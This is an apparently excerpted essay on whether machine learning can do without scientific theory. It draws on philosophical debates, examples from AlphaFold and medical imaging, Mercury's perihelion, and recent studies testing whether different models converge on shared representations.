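Liu and colleagues built three general assumptions into their network but nothing about gravity. Whether they used theory depends on what counts as theory, and philosophers have argued about this since 2008, when Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, claimed in "The End of Theory" that with enough data, scientists could work from correlations and give up on models and hypotheses.

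Hardly any philosophers accept Anderson's claim as he put it. Some think he was right about part of machine learning, while others think he was right about none of it. They also don't all mean the same thing by "theory".

### From brain scans to knee scans

In *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026) defend the part of the claim that concerns how engineers build a model. Their 2025 draft gives the example of Netty, an imaginary neural network trained to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain images. Netty's engineer is then asked to build a network that detects arthritis in MRI scans of knees. The engineer keeps Netty's design, retrains it on knee scans and perhaps adjusts a few settings if accuracy is poor. To do this, the engineer has to know the format and resolution of the images but doesn't need to know anything about cartilage.

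Netty is a *convolutional* network, which slides a small set of weights across an image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the results. For a row of pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, the weights (−1, 0, 1) give 0, 7, 7, 0, which is large only where dark meets bright. The arithmetic is the same whether the border belongs to a cavity in the brain or to a shin bone.

The rule that sets the weights contains no anatomical concepts either. Suppose a model predicts *y* as *wx*, with *w* = 1, and the data contain a case where *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. The squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16, and its slope with respect to *w* is −2*x*(*y* − *wx*) = −16. Training moves *w* a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, *w* becomes 2.6 and the error falls to (6 − 5.2)² = 0.64. The calculation is the same whether *x* is a patient's age or a bank's exposure to risk.

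Termine and colleagues contrast this with a standard model of epidemics:

d*S*/d*t* = −*βSI*, d*I*/d*t* = *βSI* − *γI*, d*R*/d*t* = *γI*.

*S*, *I* and *R* are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected, and recovered or dead, *β* is the rate of infection and *γ* the rate of recovery or death. Epidemiologists included the product *SI* because they understood that contagion requires a susceptible person to meet an infected one, and they used data mainly to estimate *β* and *γ*. Economists have since applied the model to financial risk, but they first had to assume that trouble spreads between firms roughly as a disease does, whereas Netty's engineer didn't have to assume that knees are like brains.

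Termine and colleagues call a step in building a model *theory-indifferent* if engineers can do it without the theory of the field. By theory they mean the field's laws, models, working assumptions and vocabulary, but not statistics or engineering. Engineers do sometimes use the field's theory. The claim is only that they can get an accurate model without it.

"Accurate" means accurate on new cases from the same source as the training data, which is the weakest point in the argument. A network that recognised the clinic instead of the cartilage could pass that test. Hill, Koback and Schilling found clues of this kind in knee X-rays. A network could predict from an X-ray whether the patient drinks beer, and a person needs some knowledge of knees to find that suspicious.

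### What people settle before training

Someone who knew about arthritis labelled Netty's training scans, as Termine and colleagues accept. They call a model *theory-infected* when theory has entered one of its components but played no part in how the model was built. A 2024 draft also listed a category called "theory-aid", which is absent from the 2025 draft.

They describe the infection as "asymptomatic" because engineers can ignore it while they choose settings and fit weights. But it can markedly affect what the model learns, as it did for networks trained on JPL's orbits or on ERA5.

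In 2015 the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch drew a different distinction. As Termine and colleagues quote him in the 2024 draft, data-intensive methods are *externally* theory-laden, because people have to frame the problem and choose relevant variables. But they can be *internally* free of theory, in that nobody assumes anything about causes or how the variables depend on one another. For Netty, someone decided that arthritis was worth detecting and that an MRI scan might show it, but nobody specified which pixels matter or how they combine. The epidemic equations are both externally and internally theory-laden.

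External theory accounts for two recurring effects, omission and imposed categories. Theory built into the numbers themselves is harder to classify. JPL's planetary orbits contain an assumption about how acceleration depends on distance. This is internal theory in Pietsch's sense, but it comes from the data, so an algorithm that assumes nothing about gravity will still learn it. Pietsch's distinction therefore applies well to the algorithm but can be misleading when applied to the trained model.

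Internal freedom is also never complete. Netty's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. These are very weak assumptions about how variables depend on one another, but the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner needs some.

Domenico Napoletani, Marco Panza and Daniele Struppa go further than Pietsch in *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods* (2021). On their view, these methods build a model without using any prior understanding of the phenomenon, a practice they call *agnostic science*. Analysts process the numbers under constraints that come from the data, such as putting them on a common scale, and the structure of the phenomenon can remain unknown.

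A common way to rescale an image is to subtract its average brightness from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. Pixels of 100, 120 and 140 become −1, 0 and 1, as do pixels of 200, 240 and 280. This loses little information in an MRI scan, because MRI brightness has no fixed scale and varies between scanners. But the brightness of a CT scan is calibrated to how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, and a very dense spot in a lung is often harmless. Rescaling each CT scan separately could remove that clue. Someone who knew only the file format could not tell that rescaling affects the two kinds of scan differently.

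An engineer who had never heard of this could still try both versions and keep the more accurate one, so the example doesn't show that knowledge of scanners is necessary. But a step that uses no knowledge of the subject can still, as here, remove something that matters to it.

### Whether induction needs a theory of its subject

Andrews (2024) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no stage of machine learning is free of theory. Anyone who measures something assumes that it exists, that numbers can express it and that it shows up at a certain level of detail. A file of numbers represents nothing until someone says what the numbers are about. Generalising from known cases to new ones requires assumptions that the known cases don't supply.

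For this last step Andrews relies partly on the philosopher John Norton, who argues that no universal rule makes a generalisation sound. Norton compares bismuth with wax. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can safely conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element are normally alike in this respect. The same reasoning fails for wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference in soundness comes from facts about the materials.

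Andrews concludes that machine learning has no special standing among scientific methods. In a 2025 version of the paper, Andrews adds that induction always needs both theory and evidence, and that there is no sliding scale between them.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this shows that some assumption always remains, but not that it must be about the subject being studied. A network given the melting points of thousands of samples could learn that samples of the same element melt at the same temperature and samples of wax don't. It would need a more general assumption, such as a preference for simple patterns, but no prior knowledge of chemistry.

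The claim that freedom from theory does not come in degrees is harder to accept. Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's second and third laws, while Liu and colleagues built in neither. That difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a network discovered some mechanics or had it built in.

Andrews defines theory broadly, as knowledge of the field or any conception of the thing under study, so parts of the dispute are only about the word "theory". Termine and colleagues agree that Netty's scans are theory-laden and that its engineer needs statistical assumptions, but they don't count those assumptions as theory. The two sides still disagree substantively about whether machine learning is a new kind of modelling. Termine and colleagues think it is, because engineers can move a design from brains to knees without any theoretical work.

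### AlphaFold and the elephant

Andrews also argues that trying to do without theory leads to bad science, and supports this with one success and one failure.

AlphaFold 2, the successful example, starts with a protein's chain of amino acids and collects related chains from databases. If a change at one position tends to accompany a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, since changing only one might have spoiled the fit. The network keeps one table of related chains and another of pairs of positions, and uses each to refine the other through 48 processing blocks. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the predicted structure back into the network and repeats the process.

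Biologists' knowledge also went into the loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. The score rises when AlphaFold 2 predicts amino acids that face the wrong way or bonds with impossible shapes. Andrews therefore finds theory in AlphaFold 2's data, design and training, and in the judgement that its predictions were good.

Termine and colleagues agree that AlphaFold's design is full of biology, but reply that one success with theory doesn't show that theory was needed. The program's later history partly supports them. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, did less processing of related protein chains and no longer needed the penalties for impossible bonds during training, yet it could handle many more kinds of molecule. Its data still came from decades of work by structural biologists, so they were still shaped by theory.

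The failure comes from *single-cell transcriptomics*, which measures gene activity in individual cells. Each cell has too many measurements for anyone to picture. Researchers usually compress them to a few tens of dimensions, then use a program called t-SNE or UMAP to draw the cells as points on a flat map. They search the map for groups of similar cells and for paths by which one type might develop into another.

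A flat map can't preserve all the distances between cells. Suppose four types of cell are all equally different from one another. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance apart. If the map puts the four types at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the diagonals are about 1.41, so two pairs of types look less closely related than the rest. With thousands of cells, the distortions are much worse. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter showed how little the usual maps preserve by forcing the same data into the outlines of a flower and an elephant. Andrews reports that these shapes kept the relevant distances and structure at least as well as the standard maps did.

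Chari and Pachter also found that researchers often give the same list of neighbouring cells to the program that sorts cells into groups and to the program that draws the map. The map therefore does not independently confirm the groups, even when they look distinct on it. The two half-datasets in cryo-EM had the same problem when they shared a particle picker.

Andrews blames the attempt to do without theory, and is right that these maps make it easy for people to see what they want to see. But the missing knowledge was mostly geometry and statistics. Someone who knew no biology could have found both faults, so on the narrower definition of Termine and colleagues the case isn't about theory at all. The flat map is also an ordinary human choice. Researchers use two dimensions so that people can look at the data, and a program that compared cells using the original measurements wouldn't need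 the map.

### How the verdicts on one network differ

In *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning* (2023), Jens Ulrik Hansen and Paula Quinon take the view closest to Andrews's. They argue that background theory enters when people generate data, formulate a problem, evaluate an algorithm and even design a network. Termine and colleagues object that Hansen and Quinon conflate two kinds of expert, the scientist who understands the subject and the engineer who understands the software.

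Evaluation is where Hansen and Quinon's case is most convincing. Netty's output is a probability *p* that a knee is arthritic, and somebody has to choose the value above which it raises an alarm. If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed case costs *M*, raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent one of *pM*. The alarm is worth raising when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Termine and colleagues mention a program that sorted genetic mutations into harmful and harmless at a cut-off such as 0.5, and they describe the choice of cut-off as technical. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if missing a harmful mutation is as bad as flagging a harmless one. If missing a harmful one is nine times worse, the cut-off should be 0.1. A technical choice can therefore contain a medical judgement that nobody made deliberately. Termine and colleagues could answer that choosing a cut-off is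 part of using a model, where they agree that theory is indispensable.

| | Do Netty's scans and labels carry theory? | Does fitting Netty need theory? | What counts as theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoletani, Panza and Struppa | It plays no role in the processing | No | Understanding of the phenomenon |
| Pietsch | Yes, through the choice of variables | No | Relevance (external), causes and dependencies (internal) |
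| Termine and colleagues | Yes, as infection | No | Knowledge of the field |
| Hansen and Quinon | Yes | Yes | Expert knowledge, including engineering |
| Andrews | Yes | Yes | Knowledge of the field or any conception of the subject |

Most of the disagreement is in the middle column, and the last column explains much of it. The engineer can fit Netty without theory if "theory" means knowledge of knees, but not if it means any assumption about how images behave. The column about scans and labels matters more to the question of what a model can discover, and the positions there are close together.

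Termine and colleagues suggest that philosophers should now ask whether machine learning *ought* to use more theory. The physicist Pierre-Hugues Beauchemin (2026) gives a partial answer in a talk about *unfolding*, working out what a particle detector would have recorded if it hadn't blurred its measurements. The AI method he discusses needs an inductive bias to come closer to working for any data, and he calls theory-ladenness a "desideratum" in this case.

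Some bias is useful because it can make estimates from detector data more stable. Suppose a detector sorts 100 particles into two bins but puts 20 per cent of those belonging in each bin into the other. If it counts *m* in the left bin, the estimate of the true number is (*m* − 20)/0.6. A count of 68 gives 80, but chance could easily raise the count to 74, which gives 90. If the detector misplaced 45 per cent, the same error of 6 in the count would shift the estimate by 60. Physicists limit such swings by assuming something about the answer, for instance that neighbouring bins have similar counts.

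Whether this is a good bargain depends on how well tested the assumption is, as the comparison of GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics model suggested.

### Whether a trained model can be a theory

Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* that machine learning goes directly from data to models and back again, and that some of these models function as theories. They are responding to Bogen and Woodward, who held that theories explain phenomena and do not deal directly with data. Norelli and colleagues use "directly" to mean that the process is largely driven by data, though other things also go into it.

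One of their cases is the program that won a 2017 competition to detect lung cancer in CT scans. Its training images were labelled "malignant" or "benign" based on tissue samples or on what later happened to the patient. Doctors had treated the size of a nodule, a small lump in the lung, as the main sign of cancer. The program could still distinguish malignant from benign nodules well when their sizes were matched, so it must have been using other features, such as shape or texture. It also worked on malignant nodules only 2 to 6 millimetres across.

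People chose the scans and defined the categories, but the program still weakened a belief that the experts held. It is much less clear that the program is a theory. Its finding that texture matters as well as size is closer to what Bogen and Woodward would call a phenomenon, which itself needs an explanation. Termine and colleagues class such programs with phenomenological models, which predict by fitting a convenient formula to measurements but don't explain. Boon (2020) is harsher, arguing in *How Scientists Are Brought Back into Science* that opaque models tell us nothing meaningful about the world. The lung program is a counterexample to Boon's claim, though people had to assemble the size-matched nodules before they could learn anything from it.

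Norelli and colleagues have a better candidate in *causal Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. In a textbook example, cloud (*C*) affects both rain (*R*) and whether someone turns on a sprinkler (*S*), and either can wet the grass (*W*). The diagram implies

*P*(*C*, *S*, *R*, *W*) = *P*(*C*) *P*(*S*|*C*) *P*(*R*|*C*) *P*(*W*|*S*, *R*).

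Such a network predicts both data and the effects of interventions, such as leaving the sprinkler off on a sunny day. Xue and colleagues (2019) applied an algorithm of this family to tumour data to connect alterations in the genome with changes in gene activity. They divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms, and glioblastomas, a type of brain tumour, into six. People normally call a claim about mechanisms a theory.

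The data alone don't determine the arrows, however. For two variables, *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*|*A*) always equals *P*(*B*)*P*(*A*|*B*), so records of *A* and *B* fit an arrow in either direction equally well. More variables can sometimes settle the direction, but only with an added assumption, usually that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects give further information about it. This assumption is about causes in general. Pietsch would have to count it as internal theory, while Termine and colleagues would not count it as theory of cancer.

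### Prediction and the search for new data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, argue that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can hold a theory that the existing data don't support and look for data that would. They imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. If asked whether the earth moves, the model would repeat the majority view that it doesn't.

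Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the record included many failed attempts and the doubts of several eminent sceptics. The Wright brothers believed that flight was possible and split the problem into lift, propulsion and control. In 1901 they came to distrust the published figures for lift, so they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small wings themselves. They could not have obtained those measurements by analysing the older figures.

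On this account, Netty can't suspect that arthritis begins somewhere an MRI scan doesn't show, or ask for a different test. This is true of Netty, and neither Pietsch nor Termine and colleagues would deny it, since they leave the choice of data to people.

The claim is less secure when applied to AI in general. Silver and Sutton use almost the same thought experiment, with older texts, and conclude that AI should run experiments. The 1633 example counts against learning only from text, but it doesn't favor either remedy. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 also show that a system trained on past work can do more than repeat the majority view, although a proof needs no new measurements.

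Kolkman, Lee and van Witteloostuijn (2024), in *Data science and automation in the process of theorizing*, argue that researchers need not choose between prediction and explanation. They describe a cycle in which researchers pick out the elements of a problem, explore the data with machine learning, form a hypothesis about the patterns they find, test it and then theorise. Researchers find the patterns in past data but can test the hypothesis on new data.

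Belief that goes beyond the evidence is also a poor guide by itself. Inventors of perpetual motion machines believed strongly in machines that could not work. The Wrights' theory was valuable because it helped them decide what to measure next, and because wind tunnel tests could have shown that it was wrong.

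## How measurements can contradict or exceed the ideas behind them

The Wrights' measurements could have counted against their own ideas. If theory-laden measurements in general can do this, human framing limits AI much less than the objection suggests. The best-known case of measurements counting against their makers' ideas comes from astronomy and involves the kind of planetary data that researchers have since used to train neural networks.

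### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse that slowly turns. The orbit's *perihelion*, its closest point to the Sun, moves by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the distant stars. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 arcseconds of this, including about 278 from Venus. That leaves 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, a rate at which the ellipse would take three million years to turn once.

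The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859, mainly from old timings of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. He put it at 38 arcseconds, and Simon Newcomb revised it to 43 in 1882. The data already depended on Newton's mechanics. Turning a timing into a position for Mercury requires knowing where Earth was, and Le Verrier had calculated that with Newton's laws. He used the same laws to subtract the pull of the other planets.

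Using Newton's theory to process the observations didn't protect it from refutation. If the theory is true, using it this way introduces no error, and the results should agree with it. If they don't, at least one of the assumptions is false. This is a proof by contradiction, so it needs the theory as a premise. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, because assuming the theory may build in the agreement. Theory-ladenness therefore weakens confirmation more than it weakens refutation.

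The argument fails if the processing can absorb the discrepancy by adjusting some other value. For example, an extra inverse-square force from the sun can be absorbed by assuming a slightly heavier sun. The steady turning of Mercury's elliptical orbit is harder to absorb, because changing the planet's assumed starting position or speed gives a different ellipse but not one that turns faster. Assuming that Venus was about 15 per cent heavier would have accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds, but Venus also pulls on the earth, and the earth's motion ruled out the extra mass.

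As Duhem would have expected, the discrepancy didn't show which assumption was false. In 1846 Le Verrier had kept Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its calculated path. He inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He tried the same approach with Mercury, proposing unseen bodies nearer the Sun, but decades of searching found none.

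In 1894 Asaph Hall changed the law of gravity instead. If the force falls off as 1/*r*^(2+*δ*), a nearly circular orbit turns by about π*δ* radians each time round, and *δ* = 0.00000016 gives Mercury its 43 arcseconds. But Hall's law gave the wrong motion for the Moon. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the extra turn per orbit from general relativity:

Δ*φ* = 6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *M* is the mass of the Sun, *a* is half the long axis of the orbit and *e* measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43.0. Hall had chosen *δ* to fit the answer, whereas Einstein's formula has nothing to adjust.

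A network might have found the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession from the transit timings Le Verrier used, but not from orbits calculated with Newton's laws, as in the toy solar system with an unknown force.

### Instruments that rest on a different theory

Refutation is easier still when the theory behind the instrument is not the one under test, as with Kosso's telescope. Franklin, Anderson and colleagues (1989) based their answer in *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory* on this distinction. Franklin (2015) gives the mercury thermometer as a hard case, because using it to test thermal expansion relies on the thermal expansion of mercury. One solution is to check it against thermometers that work differently, as with the freezing point of mercury.

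A case where the theories were clearly distinct began in 1964. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, were measuring the noise in a large horn-shaped antenna. Radio engineers express noise as a temperature, and with the antenna pointing straight up it came to 6.7 K. The atmosphere should have contributed 2.3 K, electrical losses in the antenna 0.8 K, and the ground no more than 0.1 K. That left

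6.7 − 2.3 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 3.5 K,

with an uncertainty of about 1 K. They taped over joints, evicted a pair of pigeons and cleaned out the droppings, but the excess hardly changed. It came equally from every direction and didn't vary with the seasons.

Robert Dicke's group at Princeton had worked out that a hot early universe should have left behind radiation of this kind, and was building a receiver to look for it. The two groups published together in 1965. Every number in the subtraction depended on theory about air, metal and receivers, which could not have biased the result toward one history of the universe over another.

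The excess could easily have gone unnoticed. In 1961 Edward Ohm, also at Bell Laboratories, had measured 22.2 K from a receiving system that used the same antenna. He expected 18.9 K, but the 3.3 K difference was within his margin of error. Penzias and Wilson had a reference source cooled with liquid helium, which let them measure the antenna's own noise much more precisely. A processing routine that subtracted any constant background would have removed the excess from their data.

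Theory also seems to distort observations more when the evidence is poor. Brewer and Lambert reviewed work in cognitive psychology and the history of science, and concluded that theory strongly affects perception only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or when the perceptual judgement is difficult. The portrait that appears in averaged noise is an extreme example of this effect in software, since those images contained no signal to counter the template's influence.

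### Traits that doctors could not see

Le Verrier was studying Mercury's orbit, but records can also contain information that nobody was looking for. The clearest examples come from medical images.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that the training set had 1,779,020 images. Many came from clinics that screen people with diabetes for eye damage. The network estimated a patient's age with an average error of 3.26 years and systolic blood pressure with an average error of 11.23 mmHg, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. Ophthalmologists do no better than guessing at a patient's sex from such photographs, but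 the network predicted it with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher score than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some later papers describe the 0.97 as 97 per cent accuracy, which is a different measure. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) describe a network that reached an AUC of 0.93. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that this network classified 86.5 per cent of photographs correctly, but only 78.6 per cent of those from an outside source.

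Researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Korot and colleagues came close to replicating it a year later, and their network relied heavily on the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. A network by Munk and colleagues relied on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Others have built a "fundus sex index" from colours and other features that a person can measure. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* says that the important factors could not be identified even with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction.

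The network may not be relying on any single cue. Suppose that some feature, such as the width of one blood vessel, differs between men and women by a quarter of a standard deviation. A doctor would hardly notice the difference, and the feature alone would predict sex with an AUC of 0.57. A hundred independent features that each differ by this much would, added together, give an AUC of 0.96. A network could therefore detect a trait reliably even though no part of the image looks different to a person.

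A model may also predict something other than what its label names. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (2020), Gerrits, Elen and colleagues used retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar and found that their network for predicting testosterone was largely predicting sex.

The results for race are more troubling. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't read from the images. On data from outside hospitals, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The team tested some obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diseases and their breast density each gave 0.61. The networks still worked on images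 filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

Part of the signal may come from how staff took the images. In 2024 William Lotter found that contrast settings and how much of the body was in the frame affected networks' predictions of race from chest X-rays. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes other models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to recognise the hospital.

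The information must have been in the images, as with the knee X-rays from which Pierson and colleagues predicted pain. But people chose every target the networks were trained to predict. Sex and race were on the patients' forms before anyone trained a network, and the racial categories on an American form are partly an administrative convention. The networks detected things that doctors could not see in the images, but only things that doctors already had names for. Still, if photographs taken to screen for diabetic eye damage can be used to distinguish men from women, they probably also contain differences that no form records. A model trained without labels might find those, though someone would then have to work out what it had found.

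### Independent instruments

When two instruments that work in different ways agree, that can show that a finding doesn't come from the assumptions behind either one. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed an example in his 1981 essay "Do We See Through a Microscope?" Electron microscopes show small dark spots in blood platelets, which might be artefacts. A fluorescence microscope, which relies on different physics, shows spots in the same places. Microscopists can check that the positions match by putting the platelets on a tiny grid with lettered squares. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false pattern.

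The French physicist Jean Perrin had used this kind of argument for the existence of atoms. By 1913 he could list thirteen ways to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen. The calculations started from phenomena as different as the blueness of the sky, the jiggling of resin grains in water and the helium that radium gives off. The answers ranged from 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³. If molecules didn't exist, it would be hard to explain why the answers were so close.

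Agreement between microscopes is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a spot is initially as likely to be real as not. Every microscope shows a real spot, and each has a one-in-five chance of showing a false one. The table gives the odds that the spot is real after several microscopes have all shown it.

| Microscopes that agree | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
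|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 3,125 to 1 | Just under 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In the middle column, a badly prepared specimen puts the same false spot in every microscope one time in ten. The rest of the time, each microscope adds a false spot of its own one time in nine, which brings its total back to one in five. The chance that two microscopes agree on a false spot is then

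0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 1/9.

More microscopes can't bring this below 0.1, so the odds never rise above 10 to 1 however many agree.

Four of the methods on Perrin's list may share an error. They used the motion of resin grains and gave values between 6.5 and 6.9, which agree well with one another but are 8 to 15 per cent higher than the modern value of 6.02. The four methods used similar grains and had much of their theory in common, so the error may come from either. The other methods showed that the overall result didn't depend on resin.

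### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Trained models can be compared in the same way as microscopes. If networks trained on different data represent the world in similar ways, the world itself may be the reason. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, with the training data as the shadows.

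A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and two networks rarely use the same numbers for anything. Researchers therefore compare how the networks arrange a set of items. Here two toy models give each item a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Huh and colleagues mainly used *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each item, this measure takes the *k* closest items in each model and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. With *k* = 1, the toy models score a perfect 1, because the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both, the car's is the truck, and so on.

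*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. Let **X** and **Y** hold the two models' numbers, with one row per item and the average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖²/(‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. With one number per item it is just the squared correlation, which is 0.25 for the toy models. They agree on what is next to what, but not on the overall layout.

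Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented images more alike. They then gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the images that the vision models represented as similar. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

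They also proved a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* match

log [*P*(*a*, *b*)/(*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

which is positive when *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance. If lightning and thunder occur together ten times as often as chance, this is log 10 whether the record consists of pixels or words. So the two networks should end up with the same similarities. But the proof requires each kind of record to preserve everything about an event, and a camera with three colour filters doesn't do that. Huh and colleagues accept that a lossy record would limit the agreement.

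"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports a highest alignment score between vision and language of 0.16 out of 1, and leaves open whether that is strong or weak. It also notes that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds are possible.

### Whether the agreement survives better tests

Two re-tests from 2026 have changed how to interpret the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. CKA, a similarity score, rises even for unrelated data when a model represents each item with many numbers and the test has few items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score.

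To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the comparison many times, and found the score *τ* that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded. They then rescaled each raw score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), as in the noise correction for cryo-EM, and set scores below *τ* to zero. The shuffling serves the same purpose as the time shifts in the search for gravitational waves.

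After the correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the upward trend with size disappeared. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even that in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In a collection that small, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the only other vehicles. With millions of pictures, a vision model finds cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008.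 Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop wasn't just an effect of size.

The score stayed steady if the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of all items. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. People take most of the photographs and write the captions, and they tend to photograph things they have words for, so this agreement is poor evidence that either model has got beyond human categories.

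Some agreement between models doesn't require training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. These scores may partly reflect chance, because the study used the ordinary form of CKA on 800 problems, and such models typically use thousands of numbers to represent each problem. Gröger and colleagues found high chance agreement under those conditions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a model's architecture predicted CKA better than the source of its data did, though it compared only four models.

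### Molecules and materials

Scientific models ought to be a better test, because many learn from data other than people's photographs and captions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms as input, while others take text such as SMILES strings, which write a molecule's structure as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). Models that were better at predicting a material's energy had representations closer to the best model's.

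Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. But their results also support a more ordinary explanation, that the similarity may partly reflect the models' training data and architecture. On familiar kinds of material, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture. On unfamiliar ones, nearly all the models did badly, represented much the same incomplete information, and grouped by architecture.

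The "data" also come mostly from calculation. Of the 34 models that take atomic positions and learned from quantum-mechanical simulations, 30 learned from simulations that use versions of one approximation, PBE, which tends to make crystals about 1 per cent too large. If thirty models agree on the size of a crystal, they may share the same error, as in the right-hand column of the microscope table. A good test of whether models have found the real physics or only learned from the same source would be to check whether they agree with experiment or with PBE in cases where PBE is known to be wrong.

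The agreement between text models and atomic models is harder to explain away, because the chemical text models learned from lists of known molecules, with no PBE simulations. Their agreement with some atomic models was higher than the best figures for vision and language models. Both kinds of chemical model probably capture the pattern of bonds, which is a real feature of molecules and also the one that chemists designed SMILES to record.

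Agreement was even stronger among protein models. Sequence models and structure models use data from different laboratory techniques, which makes them the study's closest parallel to Hacking's two microscopes. But they aren't fully independent. ProteinMPNN, one of the structure models, was also trained on sequences, because it learned to propose sequences that would fold into a given shape.

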